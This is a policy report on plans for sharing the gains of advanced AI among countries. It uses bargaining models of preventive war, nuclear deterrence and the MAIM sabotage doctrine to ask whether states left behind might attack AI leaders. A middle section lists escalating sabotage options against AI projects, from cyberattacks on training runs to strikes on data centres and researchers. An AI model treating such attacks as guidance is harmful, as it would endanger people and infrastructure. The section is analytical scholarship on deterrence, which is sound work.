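# Credible Plans for Sharing the Benefits of Advanced AI Among Countries

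## What would be shared, and why countries may doubt they will get any of it

Benefit sharing means deliberate measures that give other countries part of the gains from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), beyond what markets would bring them. The gains could come as money, access to AI systems, or help in building their own. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that the United Nations' advisory body on AI and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind have called for such measures. One of several motives is peace, since a country that expects a new technology to leave it poor and powerless has a reason to disrupt that technology while it can. A plan for sharing the gains might weaken that reason if the country believed the plan would be carried out.

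South Africa is one country that might wonder what it would gain from advanced AI. It is a middle-income country with no leading AI company, though 23.1 percent of its working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to the trade site IT-Online. That share placed it 46th of 147 economies. If American firms automated most of their own research, first in AI and then in medicine, materials and engineering, South Africa's government would see new products arrive and foreign profits rise. It would have to ask what, if anything, anyone meant to offer it. The offer might be cheap software, discounted drugs or a share of the profits.

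In this report, *advanced AI* means AI that can do most economically useful work, including research, as well as people do or more cheaply. A *rapid transition* is a period of months or a few years in which AI speeds up research and growth far beyond past rates, sometimes called a "takeoff" or "intelligence explosion". A *leading state* is one whose companies or agencies are ahead in advanced AI, currently the United States, followed by China. A *destabilising response* is an act that raises the risk of catastrophe, taken by a state that fears falling behind: theft, sabotage, racing ahead without regard to safety, or attacking now because it expects to be weaker later (an old concern in the theory of war).

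### Where the companies, chips and data centres are

Compute, the processing power of specialised chips, is the easiest part of the AI industry to count, and most of it is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world.

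Ownership is about as concentrated. By Epoch AI's count of chip purchases, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that all Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of what China has.

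The 72 percent figure measures where chips are located, and the 71 percent figure measures who owns them. If Microsoft built a data centre in Johannesburg, the chips would add to South Africa's share by location but to an American company's share by ownership, and the profit would go to the American company.

The United States also hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The main exception to American dominance is manufacturing, where one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A few places like Taiwan therefore have some leverage without leading in AI, but most countries have neither advantage.

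China has the world's second-strongest AI industry, but it is far behind the United States. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. So even China, a nuclear power, could worry about missing out on the benefits of AI, as poor countries do.

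### Why the gains may stay there

The simplest reason for doubt is that profits go to owners, and taxes on profits go mostly to the states where firms report them. In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund a universal payment costing 11 percent of GDP in the United States. If the government captures about 15 percent of the income that AI brings to capital, through taxes or public ownership, AI must become 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation on the tasks machines can do. If the government captures a third, 3.2 times is enough. Nayebi warns that firms can move profits across borders where the rules are weak. A country that buys its AI services from abroad has much less of this income to capture.

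The second reason concerns labour. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* dates outright convergence between nations to the years since 2000. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell attributes this catch-up to poor countries having plenty of labour that they use badly. Countries at the technological frontier need new inventions to grow, but those behind it can import existing machines and methods that quickly make their workers more productive.

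That works because machines and workers make each other more productive. If a country keeps adding hammers but not workers to use them, each extra hammer earns its owner less, and wages rise. Once AI and robots can do the work themselves, extra machines keep earning without extra workers, and cheap labour is no longer a reason to build a factory in any particular place. Trammell concludes that, to a first approximation, countries' incomes per person would then stay in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that labour-saving and resource-saving technology could reverse half a century of gains in developing countries, and that winner-takes-all markets would favour rich countries.

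Payments for natural resources make up only about 5 percent of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well on earth, their share of world income would not soon rise much above that. Foreigners also own much of what is in these countries' ground, including about half in South Africa. The Gulf states may still benefit from AI through their natural resources, since American firms are building data centres there because of the energy.

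The third reason is delay. In 1800 income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues that industrial technology did eventually reach Mali, but so slowly that the income gap is still five times wider than before the technology existed.

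Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives the arithmetic. It rests on two assumptions: AI raises growth in the richest economies, and poorer countries get the same boost *D* years later. Write *b(t)* for the boost to yearly growth at time *t*. Now compare the income one poor country would have with no delay, *y₀*, and the income it has with the delay, *y_D*. What the country has missed at any moment is the boost of the last *D* years:

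ln(*y₀* / *y_D*) = ∫ *b(s)* d*s*, from *t* − *D* to *t*

Once the boost has levelled off at *B* on both paths, the ratio settles at *e*^(*BD*). In the central case, frontier growth rises from 2 to 18 percent a year, so *B* is 0.16. With a ten-year delay, the ratio is *e*^1.6, or 4.95, and the country ends up with about a fifth of the income it could have had. Its income still grows a lot, but nothing in Latham-Proença's model ever closes the gap.

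I would not rely heavily on the factor of five. The 18 percent comes from a theoretical scenario in which machines do all the work. If machines take over only half the tasks people do now, growth levels off at 7.7 percent in the same model, and the ratio drops to a little under 1.8. The ten-year delay is a judgement based on history. Personal computers and mobile phones reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, and heavy use came even later.

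Some of the delay is hard to remove because it makes business sense. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. Giving Malawi the robot's software for free would hardly reduce that loss.

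### The case that the gains will spread anyway

These doubts may be too pessimistic. The first objection to benefit sharing that Clare and colleagues list is that it could prove redundant. Without any treaty, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models (AI systems that anyone may copy and run) hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling fast. Companies also want customers wherever they can find them.

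There is also a good precedent in the spread of mobile phones through the fishing industry of Kerala, in southern India, which Imam and Temple (2026) describe in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*. Fishermen could compare prices at several markets before deciding where to land their catch, and the phones brought benefits with little local research because they suited a specific problem. Similarly, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises developing economies to adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs instead of building frontier models.

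The best recent evidence on who uses AI comes from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code) in a given period. In the table, the 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), those for the first quarter of 2026 from Microsoft's next report (2026), and those for the second quarter from *微软报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

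| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap grew in percentage points in every period, and news coverage has stressed that growth, as in The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). But the ratio barely moved, so use has been rising at nearly the same proportional rate in both groups. On these figures, the South is neither catching up nor falling further behind in relative terms.

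A small country can also use AI heavily without making it. In the second quarter, Singapore's rate of AI use reached 64.3 percent, while the United States, which has most of the world's compute, ranked only 21st, at 33.0 percent.

The figures come from activity on Microsoft's own platforms, scaled up to whole populations. Our World in Data cautions in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* counts nearly four billion people who still lack the basics needed to use AI. The figures also don't distinguish light use from heavy use, so a student who asks a chatbot one question counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI.

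That last limit is the serious one, because Imam and Temple find that countries' difficulties usually start after a technology has arrived. Across the 1,097 five-year periods they studied, countries took an average of 16 years to leave the bottom group for capital, 32 for schooling and skills, and 44 for productivity, meaning the output a country gets from the capital and labour it already has. Among countries with below-median schooling and skills, leaving the lowest productivity group took 79 years. These patterns predate advanced AI, and Imam and Temple do not offer them as a forecast. AI might shorten the climb if it makes know-how easy to acquire, which tractors and computers did not do.

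The strength of the optimistic case depends mostly on how far automation goes. While much of the work still requires people, cheap AI should make them more productive and may even raise labour's share of income, as Trammell grants. Coefficient Giving concedes that if robots lag behind software, poor countries could specialise in physical work for export. Under full automation, workers and poor countries could no longer gain in these ways. People would still benefit from cheap services, but the income from owning the machines would go elsewhere.

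Suppliers can also cut off access. Clare and colleagues observe that leading states increasingly treat AI as a strategic asset and restrict its export, and that relying on foreign systems gives the supplier leverage over a country. A finance minister in Pretoria could benefit from falling prices this year and still doubt that the best systems would be for sale during a rapid transition.

### Three reasons for sharing

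People favour benefit sharing for different reasons, which imply different recipients. Those who argue from fairness hold that other countries have a moral claim to part of the gains, however they use it, so nearly all of them should get something.

The development argument is based on need, so it favours the poorest countries. Coefficient Giving estimates that faster adoption of productive AI in poor countries would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's money for each year gained. On its own scale for comparing benefits, that is equivalent to saving 115 million lives. These estimates depend on the same strong assumptions as the factor of five, but even a small fraction of them would be large by the standards of aid.

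The stability argument favours sharing with the states that could do the most damage if they felt threatened, few of which are among the poorest. Aid can wait until there is wealth to give away, but a promise meant to calm a frightened government has to come before the gains do, because that government acts on what it expects. Clare and colleagues also warn that spreading advanced systems, or the means to build them, may put dangerous capabilities in more hands and intensify the competition that sharing was meant to ease.

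Stability is the least studied of the three. Clare and colleagues give it one line in a list of geopolitical goals, suggesting that sharing could temper risky competition by making "losing" an AI race seem less damaging. They also say that basic questions about the motives, mechanisms and feasibility of benefit sharing remain unexplored. Stability is still the main focus of what follows, because it is the only one of the three that gives a leading state a selfish reason to share with its rivals.

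The argument is weak until three questions are answered. The first is what a plan would contain, since a share that matters to Malawi may mean little to China. The second is what would make the plan credible, so that others have reason to believe the promiser will benefit from keeping it or will be unable to break it. The third is whether a plan that everyone believed would reassure anyone, since some governments may fear weakness more than poverty.

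## How the fear of being left behind can lead to conflict

States sometimes start wars because they expect to be weaker later, even when nobody has attacked them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) offered a classic explanation of how this can be rational. War kills people and destroys property, so two states that fight would both have been better off agreeing to the outcome beforehand. Fearon asked what prevents such agreements.

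### Why some deal always beats fighting

Suppose that states A and B both want a province worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole province, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to A, and the same to B. Both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40, so A's share can lie anywhere between 40 and 60. (Fearon's own example has costs of $20 a side, which widens the range to between $30 and $70.)

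In general, let the prize be worth 1, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*_A and *c*_B be the two sides' costs of fighting. A accepts any share above *p* − *c*_A, and B accepts any share for A below *p* + *c*_B. The gap between those limits is *c*_A + *c*_B, the total cost of the war, so there is room for a deal whenever fighting costs anything. This holds for unequal states too, so weakness alone doesn't explain war. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning, the range would move to between 80 and 100, and B would do better to accept a small share than to fight for a large one.

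The argument assumes that the states do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can somehow divide what they are competing for. Both assumptions are fairly mild, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception to the first.

Rational states can still fail to reach the deal because each government knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't, and each gains by exaggerating its strength. If both believe they have a 90 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 80 of the 100, so no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help, since a bluffing state would make the same claims as a strong one. A state could prove its strength by revealing its war plan, but that might ruin the plan.

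Some prizes are also hard to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over who should take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon thinks such cases are rarely decisive, because states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or even draw lots. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and argues that even when a prize can't be divided, both sides would prefer some agreement to war. But they have no way to bind themselves to it, since a state that lost the draw could still fight.

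Powell's point leads to the explanation that matters most for AI, the *commitment problem*. Both sides would benefit from a deal, but one of them will later gain by breaking it, and nobody can prevent that.

### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

Now let A's chance of winning rise to 95 percent next year and stay there. Both governments can see this coming.

| | A's chance of winning | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | A's share in a deal both prefer to war |
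|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Next year | 95% | 85 | −5 | 85 to 100 |

A may sincerely offer B a permanent even split. But next year A could get 85 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 50. The most A can credibly promise to leave B is 15, and A could even leave B nothing, because by then B would rather give up the province than fight for it. If B attacks now, it can expect 40.

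A could try to make up the difference by paying B while B is still strong. Suppose the province yields 100 every year, and a war now would settle its ownership for good but reduce what each side can expect by 10 a year. Attacking is worth 40 a year to B. Peace is worth at most 100 in the first year, if A hands over the full yield, and 15 a year after that. Over three years, B does better with peace, by 130 to 120. Over four years, B does better with war, by 160 to 145, and each further year adds 25 to war's advantage. An advance payment can therefore prevent an attack when the gains from winning would last only a short time, but it is not enough when the winner will benefit for decades.

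According to Powell, if both sides care about the future nearly as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when the rise in what one state can take by force exceeds what the two save by not fighting. In the example, what A can take by force rises by 45, from 40 to 85, while the two save only 20 by not fighting. If A's chance of winning had risen to just 65 percent, what it could take by force would have risen by only 15. A could then have credibly left B with 45, and B would have had no reason to attack. Many people expect advanced AI to cause the kind of large, rapid shift in power that Powell identifies as dangerous.

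B may attack even if it doesn't expect its rival to invade. Fearon writes that the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Washington didn't expect Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the world's oil could have set terms that Americans would have had to live with. A sharing plan is meant to improve that later peace, but it raises the same doubt about whether the stronger side will keep to it.

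The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But those leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way without a war. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to take risks, but led to war only in combination with other causes.

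Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem. Powell points to Britain in the 1930s, which made repeated concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. War became more likely as that uncertainty faded, because the British government realised that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. Similarly, openness about AI projects could calm a government that overestimates its rival's lead, but it could alarm one that had underestimated it.

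Two related problems could also arise with AI. One is that when striking first greatly improves a state's chances of winning, both sides may be tempted to attack even if neither is rising. If whichever side attacks first would win 65 percent of the time, each state would need at least 55 to refrain from attacking, which adds up to 110, more than there is to share. The other is that states may be bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Advanced chips and AI models are also sources of power, so a state that hands them over to reassure a rival makes the rival stronger.

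### What a rapid transition would change

*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) applies Fearon's reasoning to a rapid AI transition, in which weapons research would also speed up. States now keep many of their commitments because they will deal with each other again and can punish cheating. A state that pulled far enough ahead could take control before others could respond, so it would not have to fear punishment. Writers on AI call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*. A government that sees a rival approaching such a lead is in B's position.

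Faster research would probably also increase secrecy, because governments would have more to hide about what their laboratories had built and what they expected to build next. A state might be unable to demonstrate a new weapon without teaching its rival how to counter it.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two ways peace could fail. *Fundamental instability* means that no peaceful settlement exists that everyone has an interest in maintaining, for example because one country will soon outmatch the rest and can't commit to not disempowering them. *Failure to navigate* means that such a settlement exists but leaders fail to reach it. They may misread the balance of power and hold out for terms they wrongly think are fair. The settlement may be too complicated and unfamiliar for them to trust in time. They may reject an arrangement out of national pride even though it would leave their citizens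 better off, or a leader may hope to gain personally from a war that others will suffer.

In the province example, the border between the two is a 70 percent chance that A wins. Up to that point, A can credibly promise B the 40 that B could win by fighting, so a war would be a failure to navigate. Above 70 percent, promises alone can't keep the peace for long.

The distinction affects what a sharing plan can do. Where leaders might miss a workable deal, an early plan can show them one and give them time to negotiate its terms. Cotton-Barratt considers this the easier danger to reduce and lists early agreements on sharing among the remedies. Under fundamental instability, a bare promise to share is worth no more than A's offer of an even split, so the plan would need some mechanism that takes the decision away from the stronger state.

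### What a worried state might do

A country can race to develop advanced AI without attacking anyone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is close in meaning to advanced AI.) In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Miles Brundage warns that fierce rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

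The trap may not be permanent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, to a model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

A country that is behind could also steal its rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the think tank IAPS, notes that if the theft can continue, a large lead may never open up. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI that exceeds people in every field that matters strategically.) China might count on such theft and see no need to attack. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has far fewer than the United States.

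States that supply the AI industry could withhold what they sell. They include some middle powers, states that don't lead in AI but make something the leaders need, such as chips or chipmaking equipment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many advanced chips it has. If they are right, a state that loses its supply of chips could see this as the start of the decline it feared, which could lead to conflict.

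The same three writers are better known for arguing that any state making an open bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project through sabotage. They call this condition *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of "mutual assured destruction". Rivals would act because the project might succeed and put them at its owner's mercy, or because the owner might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone.

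Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the world. To make it more stable, they want states to tell each other how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what goes on inside them.

Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs, followed by deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables. Assassinations of leading researchers and missile strikes on data centres and power grids are more severe. The most extreme are nuclear strikes, including a burst high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney expects attacks to become much less likely as they become more severe.

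MAIM has drawn several objections. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but questions whether it could stop AI progress permanently rather than just slow it. The threats could also escalate into war. If companies learned to protect their systems against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and the arrangement would become dangerously unstable. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack.

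Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), if rivals can hold each other back, no state would get far enough ahead to have a monopoly and share the gains from it. Promised benefits would instead be one of the terms on which both sides agreed to slow down.

The harsher forms of sabotage are preventive attacks, like the one B considers in the example of the province. Hendrycks and colleagues recall two earlier proposals for such attacks, neither of which was carried out. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it could catch up.

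### Whether nuclear weapons remove the danger

Fearon is less worried about AI than his 1995 model might suggest. In a later chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the American economy many times larger, the United States would still be unable to conquer China or Russia without unacceptable losses.

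In the example of the province, if nuclear weapons raise the cost of war from 10 to 50 for each side and nothing else changes, attacking now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 50 = 0 to B. B then has nothing to gain from attacking, even though A's chance of winning will soon be 95 percent. The value of war to A next year falls from 85 to 45, so A can credibly leave B with 55. Nuclear weapons therefore protect the weaker state from the stronger one's demands and the stronger state from a preventive attack.

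To upset this, AI would have to destroy a state's *second-strike capability*, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two specialists in technology and national security interviewed by 80,000 Hours, consider three ways it could do so: finding and destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications the rival would use to order a launch, or shooting down the missiles it fires in response.

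They find serious obstacles to each. Better sensors and pattern recognition could help an attacker search for submarines, but a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could ruin the plan. Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks, which they can hide under netting or surround with decoys. These defences are cheap and need no advanced AI. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. The United States is discussing a missile defence system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

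A government also can't test a strike on another country's entire nuclear force in advance, so its leaders would have to trust a forecast about an event that has never happened. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. Fearon likewise thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to attack.

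If Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that a nuclear power can lose the AI race without losing its independence, a sharing plan has less catastrophe to prevent. It could still help against theft and sabotage. An attacker risks little by launching a cyberattack on a data centre, particularly if nobody can prove who did it, and a nuclear threat is a poor response. A sharing plan that offers the attacker a better alternative might therefore change its decision.

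Most of the defences that Lalwani and Winter-Levy describe depend on having time to notice a new threat and respond to it. Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus", though both stress how uncertain such a scenario is. Deterrence is therefore least certain in a rapid transition, when other countries would have most reason to fear being left behind.

Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the fear of AI disabling a nuclear arsenal could be dangerous even if it never happens. A state with this fear might disperse the authority to launch, so that killing its president would not prevent retaliation. It might build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch, or threaten to set off a hidden stockpile and cause a nuclear winter. Each measure strengthens deterrence but raises the risk of an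 accidental or unauthorised launch.

They add that nuclear weapons have never deterred every attack. American nuclear weapons didn't keep Russia out of Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities to stop the invasion. A country with a monopoly on AGI might win one proxy war after another without invading a nuclear power. On this view, a plan that offered rivals only money would leave out much of what they could lose, such as influence over their own regions. The plan would also have to include assurances about arsenals and territory.

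### How likely an attack is

Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three claims and assigns each a probability. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would work as described.

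By the same figures, the chance of a damaging Chinese attack is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6, the probabilities of the first two claims). Multiplying that by the 40 percent chance that the United States wouldn't then back down gives about a 17 percent chance that both happen. These are one researcher's judgements about an unprecedented situation, and Delaney lists strong reasons on both sides of each claim. China might not notice the danger in time, might fear retaliation too much to act, or might never see a clear moment to strike, since American companies could enlarge their projects a little at a time.

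Even if the true risk were a tenth as large, reducing it would be worth a great deal. But Delaney's first claim is about the fall of the Chinese Communist Party or the end of China as a great power, and cheaper medicines and a share of profits would do little to prevent either. Delaney also finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, when the usual international pressures no longer worked.

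In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American policy institute, set out the factors that would push leaders towards an attack or hold them back, without assuming that the danger is large. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary, they find that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone who briefs governments therefore faces an awkward choice, because telling a leader how much AI could change may also make that leader fear a rival who gets it first.

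Karl Mueller of RAND similarly argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that what leaders believe about AI matters more for stability than what it can do. Those beliefs may be inaccurate. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point says there will be no equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence. Governments might panic over a breakthrough that hadn't happened, though the essay adds that uncertainty could also make them hesitate to strike first.

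Mueller sorts ways to avert an attack into three groups: protecting the targets, threatening to retaliate, and "reassure and reward", which means making it more attractive not to attack. A sharing plan is an example of the third. Mueller thinks this approach currently has better prospects with other countries than between the United States and China, because their rivalry is so intense, but that it is worth considering for those two as well. Reputations change slowly, and when a government's words and actions conflict, its rivals tend to believe the actions. If Washington announced a generous plan while racing as hard as it could for dominance, Beijing would probably judge Washington's intentions by the racing rather than the plan.

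## How a promised share changes the calculation

In the example of the province, A and B competed for a prize that was always worth 100. Advanced AI could make the prize hundreds of times larger, and the engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk that this would change rivals' incentives. If everyone could become enormously richer, each side would gain far more by securing a good share than by holding out for the largest one. Drexler repeated the argument in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. "Paretotopian" refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto, after whom economists name changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

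### Why a larger prize can make greed a bad bet

The argument uses *logarithmic utility*, the assumption that each doubling of resources is worth the same to their owner. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Drexler gives no figures for the risk of conflict, but they are easy to add. Suppose two equal powers hold 50 units each, and AI will multiply the total by *k*. If they share evenly, each ends up with 50*k*. One of them could instead try to grab 90 percent of the total, or 90*k*. If the attempt leads to conflict, the growth never comes and both stay at 50. Measured from today's level, the even split is worth ln *k*, a successful grab is worth ln(1.8*k*), and conflict is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance that a grab leads to conflict, grabbing pays only when

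(1 − *q*) × ln(1.8*k*) > ln *k*, which means *q* < ln 1.8 / ln(1.8*k*)

| Total resources grow | Even split gives each | A successful grab gives | Grabbing pays if the risk of conflict is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 75 | 135 | 59% |
| 10-fold | 500 | 900 | 20% |
| 100-fold | 5,000 | 9,000 | 11% |
| 1,000-fold | 50,000 | 90,000 | 8% |

In every row, a successful grabber gets 1.8 times as much as an even split would give, and under logarithmic utility that gain is always worth the same. The essay calls the difference between 50 and 90 percent "relatively small" after a huge expansion, but acknowledges in a footnote that logarithmic utility does not make it any smaller. The amount the grabber puts at risk, however, grows from about 0.6 of a doubling in the first row to ten doublings in the last.

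Drexler adds in the same footnote that most people would care more about doubling their present income than about doubling a fortune they had just been promised. This would strengthen the argument. If each doubling were worth half as much as the one before, the threshold would be 47 percent with 1.5-fold growth and about 0.04 percent with thousandfold growth.

The threshold also depends on how much a conflict destroys. If it destroyed nine-tenths of what each side has today, the threshold would be 18 percent with 1.5-fold growth and 6 percent with thousandfold growth. The prospect of abundance therefore adds less restraint between nuclear powers, which already have a great deal to lose.

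A war might also leave the growth intact and only decide who gets it. Suppose the province will soon yield 100,000 instead of 100, whoever holds it, and fighting still costs each side 10. B can expect 49,990 from attacking now. Next year, when A's chance of winning has risen to 95 percent, the most A can credibly leave B is 5,010, so the growth makes B's motive to attack much stronger. If the war would prevent the growth, attacking is worth only the original 40, and B does far better to wait. Drexler's argument applies better to sabotage that wrecks data centres and sets everyone back than to a war in which one side could capture them.

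The victim's calculation changes too. With 1.5-fold growth, a rival's grab leaves the victim with 15 units, so it has good reason to resist. With thousandfold growth, the grab leaves it with 10,000, 200 times what it has now. If it cared only about resources, it would do better to accept this than to fight, and the grabber could count on that. In the talk, Drexler warns that "greed brings risk", but abundance may reduce that risk as well as the rewards of greed. This weakens the case that the strong will choose to be fair. A fairly small share might also be enough to keep the weaker side from attacking, if that side believed it would receive the share.

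### The case for an early deal

Drexler's two powers foresee the gains and only have to divide them. Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) considers powers that do not yet know which of them will come out ahead. Suppose the United States and China each have 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1.

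On a logarithmic scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and a single unit is worth 0, so a power whose chance of winning is *p* values the race at 4*p*. At even odds that is 2, the same as receiving 100 units for certain. A deal to share equally would give each power 5,000 units, 50 times as many.

The logarithm of 5,000 is about 3.7, so a power prefers an even split to the race as long as 4*p* is below 3.7, or *p* is below about 0.92. The same limit applies to its rival, whose chance is 1 − *p*, so both prefer an even split when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, both still prefer some deal to the race, but the favourite has to get more than half.

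Moorhouse measures the gain from a deal by its *surplus*, what is left of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least its rival accepts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 75% | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 37% |
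| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |

The surplus falls as one side pulls ahead because the favourite's demand grows tenfold for every 25 percentage points added to its chance of winning. The rival's demand shrinks, but it was so small to begin with that this offsets little of the increase.

Waiting therefore reduces the expected surplus. If the odds are even today and everyone expects them to be 90 to 10 by next year, the surplus will drop from 98 to 60 percent of the total, whichever side is ahead. Moorhouse compares this to insuring a house against lightning, which is only useful to the owner and the insurer before it strikes. The result also holds when one side is already ahead. A rational government can't expect the odds to move in its favour, since it would already have adjusted its estimate, and the surplus shrinks more when the odds move away from even than it grows when they move back.

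The favourite may still want to hold out for better terms. Suppose it has an 80 percent chance now, is equally likely to have a 65 or 95 percent chance next year, and expects any deal to divide the surplus equally. A deal today would give it about 5,790 units and its rival 4,210. Waiting would give the favourite either 5,190 or 8,150 units, a gamble it values as much as a certain 6,500. The rival values its side of that gamble at only 2,980, so it can offer the favourite a larger share to settle now. Any deal today that gives the favourite between 6,500 and 7,020 units is better for both than waiting.

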